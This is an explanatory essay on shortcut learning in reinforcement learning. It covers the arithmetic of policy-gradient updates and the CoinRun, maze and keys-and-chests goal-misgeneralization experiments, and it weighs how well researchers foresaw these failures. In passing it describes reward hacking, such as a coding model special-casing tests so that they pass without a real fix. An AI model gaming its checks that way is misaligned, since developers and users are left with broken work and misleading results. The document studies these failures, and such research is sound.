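# Shortcuts That Machine-Learning Researchers Foresaw and Training Still Produced

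## How training can select a shortcut its designers know about

Machine-learning systems sometimes learn a shortcut, a way of doing well in training that differs from what their designers wanted. A game-playing program trained to fetch a coin may learn to run to the place where the coin usually lies, and a program trained to repair software may learn to make the tests pass without repairing anything. Fetching the coin and repairing the software are the *intended objectives*. Running to the usual place and passing the tests are *proxies*, which accompany the intended objective in training but can be achieved without it.

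Shortcuts often take researchers by surprise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. In a smaller group of cases, somebody had described the shortcut before training began, or had built something to prevent it, and the system learned it anyway. Negligence may explain some of these cases, but the arithmetic of training makes them less strange than they seem.

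### What one training update does

Most of the cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program, called a *policy*, turns observations (the pixels of a game, the text of a bug report) into actions (a key press, a line of code). In each round of training, the policy makes a batch of attempts, partly at random, and a reward function that the designers wrote scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely, and the adjusted policy makes the next batch.

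The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, fits in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it in essentially this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy (the weights, in a neural network), and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those numbers.
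- $\tau$ is one attempt from start to finish, a sequence of situations $S_t$ and actions $A_t$ at steps $t$.
- $G(\tau)$ is the return, the total reward that the attempt earned.
- $\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $A_t$ in situation $S_t$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make that action more probable there.
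- $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}$ is the average over the attempts that the current policy makes.
- $J(\theta)$ is the expected return, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the change in $\theta$ that raises it fastest.

For each attempt, the algorithm finds the change that would make the attempt's actions more likely and applies it in proportion to the return. A negative return reverses the change and makes the actions less likely, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Every action in the attempt has the same multiplier, so if the coin came at the end, the necessary jump and the pointless hop both get full credit.

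The probability of an attempt is the product of the chance of the starting situation, the policy's chance of each action, and the environment's chance of each next situation and reward. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. They still affect the average, which is taken over the attempts the environment makes possible.

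### Two strategies, one reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with a game in which a coin is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training. A simplified, hypothetical policy for this game chooses among three strategies, "go to the coin", "go right" and "flail about". The first two collect the coin on every training level and earn 10, while flailing earns nothing. Before training, this policy flails 75% of the time, goes right 20% of the time and heads for the coin 5% of the time.

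Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyzed this kind of simplified choice in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The push on each strategy equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average at the start is 2.5, so both successful strategies have an advantage of 7.5. "Go right" gets a push of 0.20 × 7.5 = 1.5, and "go to the coin" gets 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375. Although the rewards are identical, the push on "go right" is four times as large because the policy tries it four times as often.

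| | Go to the coin | Go right | Flail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| After one update | 6.7% | 82.7% | 10.6% |
| After two updates | 3.4% | 94.6% | 2.0% |

The updates use a step size of 1, much larger than a real run would use. "Go to the coin" earned full reward every time, but its probability still fell in the second update. Swapping the two starting probabilities also swaps the columns, so the reward has no effect on which behavior training favors.

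Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when a language model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, all policies that always succeed are equally optimal, however they divide probability among the correct answers. The training dynamics alone determine which division a run ends up with. A poor starting policy can hinder training even when the intended action has a strictly higher reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies over three actions. The first gives the best action a probability of 5% and an inferior action 1%, and the second swaps those probabilities. From the second policy, training first moves toward the inferior action, and the probability of the best action falls before it recovers.

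A network builds its behaviour out of whatever features it picks up, and some behaviours are easier to build than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the behaviour that results to random initial weights and to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and algorithm to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected training to favour proxies, because a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended objective or may bring reward more often along the way. Their agent could run to the right without recognising the coin, and it mostly ran past the coin once they had moved it.

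### One level in a hundred

Suppose the designers understand this and put the coin somewhere else in one level out of every hundred. That makes it a *distinguishing level*, one where pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended objective. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalised this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They point out that the other levels never provide a signal against competently pursuing the proxy, however many of them a run includes.

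With the extra level, "go right" earns 9.9 on average instead of 10. The initial pushes toward "go right" and "go to the coin" become 1.484 and 0.376, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 4. After two updates, "go to the coin" has a probability of 3.5%, compared with 3.4% without the extra level.

Once the policy's early random behavior has died away, training does push it toward the coin. Take a policy that goes right 97% of the time and to the coin 3% of the time. Its average reward is 9.903, so the coin strategy has an advantage of 0.097, and the push toward it is about 0.003 per update. The coin strategy needs roughly 200 updates to become as likely as going right. A run that uses exact averages and continues long enough would reach that point. But a run that stops when its score is within 1% of the best possible may end before then, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a theorem to that effect.

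Real runs also estimate their averages from samples, which makes the problem worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for training language models, makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt only with the others in its group. If the distinguishing level gets a group of eight attempts, each with a 3% chance of heading for the coin, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. The rest of the time, all eight run right and earn nothing. Each reward then equals the group's average, so the update is zero from the only level that could separate the two strategies.

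The toy example leaves out the fact that a network uses the same weights on every level. This could help training avoid the shortcut, because one lucky success with a displaced coin may change the network's behaviour everywhere. Experiments are needed to find out how many counterexamples a real run requires.

### Where knowledge can get in

Nothing in the formula stands for what the designers know. Imagine two teams running the same code on the same levels from the same initial weights. One team has circulated a memo predicting that the agent will run right, and the other has never thought about it. Their updates are identical. (Whether knowledge might matter to selection in some deeper sense is a philosophical question, but it does not alter the sums.)

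The memo makes a difference only if someone changes a quantity in the formula. The team can change the data, which determines the starting situations, or the environment, for instance by blocking an action or changing its consequences. It can rewrite the reward, which changes $G$, or start from a different model, which changes the initial $\theta$. With a language model, it can also add instructions, which become part of the situation $S_t$ that the policy reads before acting.

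A *guard* is a measure meant to keep training from selecting a foreseen proxy. Training *selects* a proxy when it makes the proxy more likely, and nobody has to choose it. Hidden tests and penalties are guards, and so is a *monitor*, a program or model that reads an attempt and flags suspected cheating. Each guard changes how training pushes the model by some amount. Moving the coin in one level out of a hundred was also a guard against the right proxy, but it changed those pushes very little.

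### When the reward is right and when it is wrong

The term "shortcut" covers two different failures. In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward was correct in training, but in new situations the policy competently pursues a proxy and earns little reward. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin runs to the end of the level and misses the coin. In *reward hacking*, the policy earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want. For example, a coding model passes its tests by *special-casing*, which means writing code that returns the answers those particular tests expect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to an underspecified objective and reward hacking, which it calls "specification gaming", to an incorrect one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by score, because a system that exploits a misspecified reward still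 scores well on it.

This difference affects how designers can act on a warning. More varied levels can work against goal misgeneralization, since the reward already favours the coin wherever it lies. Adding new problems may do nothing to stop reward hacking, because the same faulty reward will score those too. The reward may even favour the shortcut. If honest repairs pass the tests 40% of the time and special-cased ones pass 90% of the time, the update favours special-casing, and it continues to do so after the starting probabilities have stopped mattering.

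Sorting a case into one category or the other requires knowing which behavior was rewarded in training, and outsiders often don't know that. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the raters had mostly seen harmless questions. But the raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. A case can also fit both categories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the goal can then also generalize badly.

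### Four things that pass for foresight

"They saw it coming" can mean at least four things, and the coin game has an example of each.

1. Somebody names a kind of failure: trained agents may end up pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries back to at least 2016.
2. Somebody names the specific proxy: an agent that always finds the coin at the right-hand end may learn to run right.
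3. Somebody forecasts that training will select the proxy, ideally with a probability attached.
4. Somebody installs a guard, such as moving the coin in some of the levels.

Researchers can name a possible proxy without predicting that training will select it. Shah and colleagues say that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralization does not let researchers predict which goal a run will produce, only that either is possible. Researchers may also guard against a shortcut they don't expect. When they do expect one, they may leave it unguarded because they want to observe the failure, and Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display it. If such an experiment produces the failure, it supports the forecast but does not test whether a guard would have helped.

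The lesson to draw from a bad outcome depends on what people had predicted and what they did about it. If they had predicted only the general kind of failure, they had little to act on. If they had identified the specific proxy and done nothing, the problem was priorities or incentives. If they had added a safeguard against that proxy, it was too weak or in the wrong place. This last case is the most informative for anyone designing the next safeguard.

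### Why the record has to come first

A claim that researchers foresaw a shortcut needs a record dated before the training run, such as a paper, a forum post, a design document, or a guard already in the code. People's later accounts of what they expected are much weaker evidence, even when honest.

In the classic demonstration, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China and fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union. Some time after each trip, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a marginally significant difference. On the line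 that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, students remembered giving about 58% to an event they had first rated at 10% and later believed had happened.

These were students judging politics, and many never returned for the second round, but the effect has held up since. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that about 400 participants misremembered their earlier confidence in a task as closer to how well they had done, and that the experiment's training made no significant difference. A researcher recalling a training run from last year relies on the same kind of memory and has more at stake.

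In some sciences, researchers preregister their predictions, filing them publicly before running the experiment. AI publication venues did not require this when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. Evidence of foresight in machine learning therefore depends largely on what people happened to write down and publish in time. This creates a bias, because readers quote the old posts that turned out right and forget the ones that named a proxy no system ever learned. A dated record can show that a particular person foresaw a particular shortcut, but working out how often such warnings come true would require counting the failed ones as well.

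## The CoinRun agent and the coin at the end of the level

The coin game is a real program called CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to expose a different shortcut, memorizing the training levels. Researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so an agent that had memorized a route looked as good as one that could play. CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), generates its own levels, so researchers could train an agent on thousands of them and then test it on new ones.

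The character starts at the far left of each level, with deadly obstacles between it and the coin. The level ends when the character takes the coin, dies, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

The design worked as a guard against memorization. After training on 100 levels, the stronger of two networks completed 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. After training on 16,000, it completed about 98% of both. But the new levels came from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that ran right and dodged whatever was in the way would have passed this test as easily as one that looked for coins.

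In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, published a year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) included a slightly altered CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They argued that an agent can master such a game only with a policy that handles everything the generator varies. In CoinRun, the generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the end of the level.

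### What the agent did when the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment that made CoinRun a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022 with Langosco as first author, introduced the term for this failure. The researchers trained an agent on Procgen's unmodified CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image at each step and chose a movement. Training used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

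The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a more cautious relative of REINFORCE. It trains two things together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the following quantity, written here with the clipping range of 0.2 that the team used:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\mathrm{Adv}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\mathrm{Adv}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(A_t\mid S_t)}$$

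- $\rho_t$ compares the probability of an action under the adjusted policy with its probability under the policy that made the attempt.
- $\mathrm{Adv}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after that action than the critic had predicted.
- The clipping removes any incentive to raise a good action's probability by more than 20%, or to cut a bad one's by more than 20%, on the strength of one batch.

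The critic's target shrinks by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay before the reward. The correct estimate is 10 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.1, when the coin is 500 steps away, and about 9.5 when it is 50 steps away. In training, the correct estimate for a successful agent therefore rises as it nears the right-hand end. PPO makes learning more stable, but it does not favor either looking for the coin or running right.

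For the test, the team generated new levels and put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the gaps and avoided the enemies and saws. It sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

Unlike in an ordinary breakdown, the agent kept its skills in this failure. In a talk about the work, Langosco and colleagues presented it alongside a second failure in the same game, in which they changed the contrast of the images and the agent's capabilities did not carry over. An observer who knew nothing about the reward would have seen the agent play well in the first case and badly in the second.

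It is debatable whether the second agent made a mistake. The coin was at the end of the level throughout training, and Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin. They answer that rewards in more realistic tasks are likely to be ambiguous in the same way.

### Who expected it

The experimenters foresaw this failure. The contributions statement in the 2022 paper credits Lee Sharkey with conceiving the demonstration. The project grew out of the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers form teams and try out safety research. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the team's main goal was to produce explicit demonstrations of this kind of failure. Sharkey was also on a separate team at the camp that studied the internal workings of a CoinRun agent, so he probably knew the game well.

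Koch and Langosco also described the project on the forum LessWrong, where Koch's username is jbkjr. In their post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), they hoped to convince the wider machine-learning community of a problem that "may already seem obvious to many in this community", meaning the forum's readers.

This is good evidence of foresight, though it falls short of a dated forecast. The credit to Sharkey appeared after the results. For two of their other games, a maze and a game of keys and chests, Koch and colleagues cite forum posts that had proposed the experiment beforehand, but they cite none for the coin. The evidence comes instead from the design of the test, since researchers would not move the coin and leave everything else in the game unchanged unless they suspected that the agent may be following something else.

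Koch and colleagues' theory did not commit them to a prediction either. They give three conditions for such a failure: training is varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy tracks the reward during training, and the two later separate. CoinRun with a moved coin plainly meets all three. But they say the conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy, because that depends mostly on the learning system's inductive biases.

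Cobbe and colleagues, who made the game, state in their 2018 paper that the coin lies at the far right, but they say nothing about what an agent might learn from this fixed position. Another game in the paper, CoinRun-Platforms, does not have this problem, because it scatters several coins at random and the character sometimes has to retrace its steps. They scattered the coins to make the agent explore and remember. They present the game as a harder task and do not suggest that it fixes a flaw in the original.

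The 2019 paper doesn't mention the shortcut either, although one of its results looks suggestive in hindsight. To find out what score was trivially achievable in each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its view of the game masked. In CoinRun this policy scored 5 out of 10, which means it collected the coin about half the time without seeing the coin or the obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues used the score to put results from different games on a common scale and drew no conclusion about what an agent that could see the game would look at.

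The closest thing to a warning came from OpenAI in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Jacob Hilton, its main contributor, had also co-written the Procgen paper. The team trained an agent on the original CoinRun and examined which parts of the image influenced its critic. Some objects had the opposite effect on the critic from the one the team expected, and they suspected that correlations in the levels were the cause. They gave the example that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level.

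Hilton and colleagues worked through how this correlation could affect the critic. Suppose its estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the total would be the same. Koch and colleagues exploited the same confound a year later, but Hilton and colleagues raised it as a difficulty in reading their diagrams. They did not suggest that the agent might prefer the end of the level to the coin, and they did not move the coin to find out. If foreseeing a shortcut requires naming the proxy the agent might pursue, they noticed the correlation but did not foresee the shortcut.

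A careful reader in 2020 could even have reasonably concluded from their results that the agent had learned to value coins. One of the features they found in the network responded strongly to coins, and coins generally raised the critic's estimate. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared beside a wall, the critic misidentified it as a coin and its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

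Koch and Langosco later put that agent into levels with a moved coin. It behaved like theirs, running to the end unless it bumped into the coin by accident, as jbkjr and Langosco report in a footnote. This is a rough real-life version of the two teams that differ only in whether they have a memo. Koch and Langosco trained their agent hoping to exhibit the shortcut, OpenAI trained its agent with no thought of it, and both agents ran to the right. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used a different network, about ten times as many training steps and the older version of the game, but the shortcut did not depend on the experimenters wanting to see it.

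### A demonstration has no guard to fail

The team knew about the confound and kept it because the experiment was designed to study it. They did not vary the coin's position in the main training run, penalize the agent for passing a coin, or do anything else to steer it away from the proxy. The result would be a case of failed prevention only if they had scattered the coins in training and the agent had still learned to run right.

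The CoinRun case gives little evidence of how often models learn a proxy that somebody has foreseen. A team that wants to demonstrate a shortcut looks for a game in which the proxy is perfect and its separation from the goal is easy to film, and CoinRun fits this description very well. Engineers building a product want to avoid shortcuts, and their tasks are usually messier. Koch and colleagues make a similar concession when they write that their experiments show that such failures exist but do not prove that they will occur in problems of interest.

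Foreseeing the shortcut still helped the team choose the one change to the test levels that would reveal whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or to run to the end of the level. Two years of scores on the standard benchmark had not revealed this. The team's foresight also made a remedy obvious, which was to vary the coin's position during training. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

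### The actor and the critic learned different things

The team had expected a proxy. They seem not to have expected two.

The diagrams in the OpenAI study suggested that the critic assigned value to coins, yet the actor ran past them. PPO allows this kind of split. In Koch and Langosco's agent, the actor and critic share an image-processing network but learn from different signals. Training adjusts the actor toward actions that turned out well and the critic toward accurate predictions. The agent doesn't use the critic to pick actions during play, so the actor can do things that the critic rates poorly.

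jbkjr and Langosco went back to OpenAI's published agent and applied OpenAI's own tools to levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer counted in the critic's favor. They then followed the critic's estimate through one whole episode. It may have risen a little when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall did. They concluded in June 2021 that the actor and the critic had both come to favor the proxy over the coin, and they wrote of it as a single proxy, getting to the end of the level.

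By the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues had tested this more directly. Maps of what influenced the critic gave large weight to the end wall and only occasional weight to the coin. They warn that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin, so they also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. To test the actor, they made the end wall passable. If the agent had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but in 114 episodes it walked through every time it reached the wall.

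Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic's estimates of how soon the reward would arrive followed the end wall, because seeing the wall was a reliable sign that the reward was near. The actor learned to go right, since that was nearly always the correct direction whether or not the wall was in view.

The prediction that the agent would go to the end of the level was good enough for designing the test with the moved coin, but it was slightly wrong about the actor, and that error matters to anyone who hopes to act on the prediction. A designer who tried to prevent the shortcut by changing the wall's appearance from level to level might have removed the cue the critic relied on without changing the actor's behavior. An inspector who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall, even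 though the agent walked through the wall.

### Does the agent really ignore the coin?

According to the 2021 paper, the agent generally ignores the coin completely. In an independent replication, reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the same method and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which at first seems to contradict the 2021 paper.

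Most of those coins, however, were simply in the way. Armstrong and colleagues built a baseline that cannot see anything and chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected 55.50%. They were testing a method of their own, called ACE, which lets an agent look at levels with moved coins without receiving any reward there and propose two candidate goals. A person can then pick the right one by comparing two pictures. Their results put the standard agent in perspective:

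| Agent | Moved coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the coin | 71.70% |

The gap of 3.63 percentage points between the first two rows is too large to be luck, since with 50,000 levels for each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. The gap has more than one possible cause, but Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which lets it travel further and pass more coins. In one level they watched, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. The figures come from a company presenting its own proprietary method, although that gives it no obvious reason to overstate the standard agent's performance.

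A baseline of random movements cannot separate skill from interest in the coin, because it lacks both. Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison for this purpose, an invisible coin. An agent that paid no attention to the coin would miss it equally often whether or not it could see it. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline. So the coin does seem to have some pull, and "ignores completely" is too strong. (The 2022 results and Armstrong's percentages are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the earlier one, and that an author of the 2022 paper confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines.)

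The agent's failure to turn back is also hard to interpret. The game keeps the character at the center of the image, and Hilton and colleagues observed that coins never appear in the left half during training. An agent that has run past a moved coin therefore sees it in an unfamiliar position. Perhaps it recognizes the coin and ignores it, or perhaps it doesn't recognize it as a coin. Viewers can't tell which from the video. But the unfamiliar position doesn't explain why the agent runs past the coin in the first place, when the coin is still ahead of it on the right.

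Jacob Hilton raised another complication in a comment under jbkjr and Langosco's post. The original CoinRun shows the character's speed with two small gray squares in the corner of the image, and the Procgen version leaves them out. OpenAI's published agent had trained with the squares, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, so the agent faced two changes at once. This could matter for the search for coin detectors, because the feature that responded to coins in the 2020 study also responded to the speed square when the character was running right at full speed. Without the squares, that feature may behave differently regardless of where the coin is.

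Hilton's point weakens the analysis of what the OpenAI agent's critic responded to and makes the footnote about that agent's behavior harder to interpret. It does not affect the main experiment, in which Koch and colleagues used Procgen levels for both training and testing. Hilton had no doubt about the behavior and wrote that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

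## Predictions for a maze and for keys and chests, made before the experiments

The forum posts that proposed the CoinRun team's other two games, and the comments under them, include predictions made before anyone had trained an agent.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a maze, and Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests, in posts that are almost certainly both from 2019. Langosco and colleagues date Barnett's post to 2019 but Hubinger's to 2020. However, Barnett's post refers to a suggestion Hubinger had made a few days earlier, and a commenter under Hubinger's post mentions Barnett's game. Either year is before the results came out in 2021.

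### An arrow at the exit

Hubinger wanted a clear demonstration of what researchers later called goal misgeneralization. In the example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The experimenters then put the agent in a larger maze and move the arrow away from the end. An agent with no general skill at mazes would get lost, and an agent with the intended objective would go to the end. Hubinger worried about an agent that navigated the larger maze expertly but went to the arrow.

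One reader liked the example but could not tell whether the agent was supposed to want the arrow or the exit.

Hubinger also guessed that models favor proxies that are easier for them to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of their input, and hoped to test this in an environment that contained some proxies with these properties and some without. A slightly earlier post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, explains that understanding which proxies models use in which situations would let researchers work out the most likely failures and the best ways to steer training away from them.

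Hubinger saw that the experiment could succeed and still prove something trivial. If experimenters deliberately build a game in which two rewards are exactly equal throughout training, nobody should be surprised if the agent later follows the wrong one. Hubinger thought that observation already captured much of the real problem, but wanted to show it in an environment natural enough that critics could not blame the setup.

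Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal and was later the lead author of Shah et al. (2022), replied with several doubts. Shah thought it basically inevitable that ordinary training would lead to a wrong objective, because so many objectives are possible, and so saw less value in finding out which one the agent would learn. Shah's main doubt was whether the agent's skills would carry over to changed mazes. Shah thought the agent would more likely than not still navigate competently toward one target or the other if the experimenters moved only the arrow, but would more likely than not fail altogether if they also enlarged the maze.

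Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about what kind of network the experiment needed. Hubinger believed the network had to do some kind of internal search, because otherwise it would have no objective that could go wrong. Shah replied that a network could learn rules of thumb that look nothing like search and still work in new places.

### The agent went to the corner

Langosco and colleagues adapted the idea to Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese that is normally in a random spot. They trained their agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then tested it with the cheese in random spots. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

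Shah correctly predicted the result of the easier test: the agent still navigated well when the target moved. The experiment did not test the forecast about larger mazes. Shah also seems to have been right about the network. Langosco and colleagues used ordinary feedforward networks, which carry no memory from one step to the next, and added no search procedure. They do not claim to know whether the networks learned to search internally. When the results appeared, Shah commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post that it was good somebody had finally run these experiments, and called CoinRun an especially clear example.

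Hubinger's worry about triviality applies more to the maze than to CoinRun. The experimenters fixed the cheese in the corner themselves, but CoinRun's makers had put the coin at the far right well before anyone planned this test.

The result was also the opposite of Hubinger's example, in which the agent follows the visible marker and ignores the place. The mouse went to the place and ignored the visible object. If an agent with the same tendency had trained on Hubinger's maze, and the exit had stayed where it was in training, it would have walked past the displaced arrow to the exit, and Hubinger would have counted that as a success. The tendency counted as a failure in the mouse's maze because the designers there wanted something different.

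Hubinger's general hypothesis does not settle which goal an agent will learn either, because its two parts can favor different goals. A brightly colored object seems simple to specify in terms of pixels, while heading up and to the right seems easy to aim for. jbkjr and Langosco explained the CoinRun and maze results by the simplicity of the actions, but only after seeing what the agents had done. The commenter adamShimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. If simplicity can explain either outcome, a designer cannot use it to predict which will occur.

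A designer who only wants to prevent the shortcut may not need to know in advance which feature the agent would follow. As with the coin, if the cheese's position varies in training, only going to the cheese reliably earns the reward, whichever feature the agent would otherwise have followed. The position may need to vary widely, since the mouse still favored the corner when Langosco and colleagues let the cheese vary within a small region around it. Knowing which feature the agent is likely to follow matters more to someone deciding whether the safeguard is worth adding, or trying to predict what an agent already in use will do.

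### Barnett's keys and chests

Barnett proposed training an agent in a maze that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it steps on, any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both the key and the chest. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, since it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key.

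The test reverses the proportions of keys and chests. Barnett predicted that the agent would spend all its time collecting keys and earn no reward. To check this, Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, which would collect keys and open chests, respectively, as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, the experimenters could be confident that it had learned the proxy of collecting keys.

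This is close to a full forecast, because Barnett named the proxy, explained why training would favor it, and described what the agent would do when the proportions of keys and chests changed. The game is also harder to dismiss as trivial, because picking up a key and opening a chest are different events even during training.

One commenter thought the outcome would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that could see the whole maze could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would still earn the full reward when keys became plentiful. An agent that saw only the five-by-five patch around it would have to explore, and would need a network with memory to keep track of where it had been. Picking up every key in sight would work well for this agent in training. After the reversal, the commenter expected it to keep gathering keys without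 looking for chests, but guessed that it would still open any chest it saw.

Langosco and colleagues built the game from Heist, another of the Procgen games. They put in twice as many chests as keys for training and twice as many keys as chests for the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of the keys. The game displays the keys the agent has collected in the top right corner of the image, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

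Barnett had named the right proxy but overestimated the damage. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent collected as many keys as possible and still visited chests sometimes. The commenter's guess was closer on this point. But the commenter had thought key hoarding more likely in an agent with a narrow view and a memory, and these agents did it without a memory.

In the comments on the results, adamShimi proposed a different description: the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests, so it still gets its reward, but later. Langosco and colleagues say that hoarding keys brings no benefit and would lower the agent's return once delayed rewards count for less. Key hoarding is clearly goal misgeneralization when the agent gets stuck chasing its own inventory and earns little reward. In the other episodes it is a borderline case, milder than a mouse that walks to an empty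 corner.

Hubinger had also predicted which kind of failure would appear first. A cleaning robot might come to value sweeping, which makes the room clean as a side effect. Or it might value dirt in its dustpan and clean the room as a means of getting it. Hubinger expected the first kind of failure to be easier to produce, because the second requires the robot to plan further ahead. Hoarding keys and walking to the corner where the cheese lies are both like sweeping, because they lead to open chests and cheese as side effects. (Langosco and colleagues call the keys an "instrumental" goal, but Hubinger used that word for the dustpan case.) These results fit the prediction but don't test it much, because none of the games was like the dustpan case.

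### Color against shape

In the maze with the corner, the agent could learn to seek either a place or an object. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent could learn to seek an object by its color or by its shape. The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line in random positions, so it could not rely on position. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the earlier version that jbkjr and Langosco describe, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

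In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents like these follow color rather than shape, as a forecaster might naturally conclude. They first noticed that the original test had been uneven. The game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both shapes stayed visible. This also shortened a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

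Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents on the yellow line with identical code, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, though several navigated well and had no preference. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

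The agent's apparent choice between color and shape was largely an arbitrary choice of color channel. Computers store an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red or its green content, and nothing in training favors one over the other. An agent that relies on green will treat a green line as the target, while one that relies on red will pass over it and go to the yellow gem.

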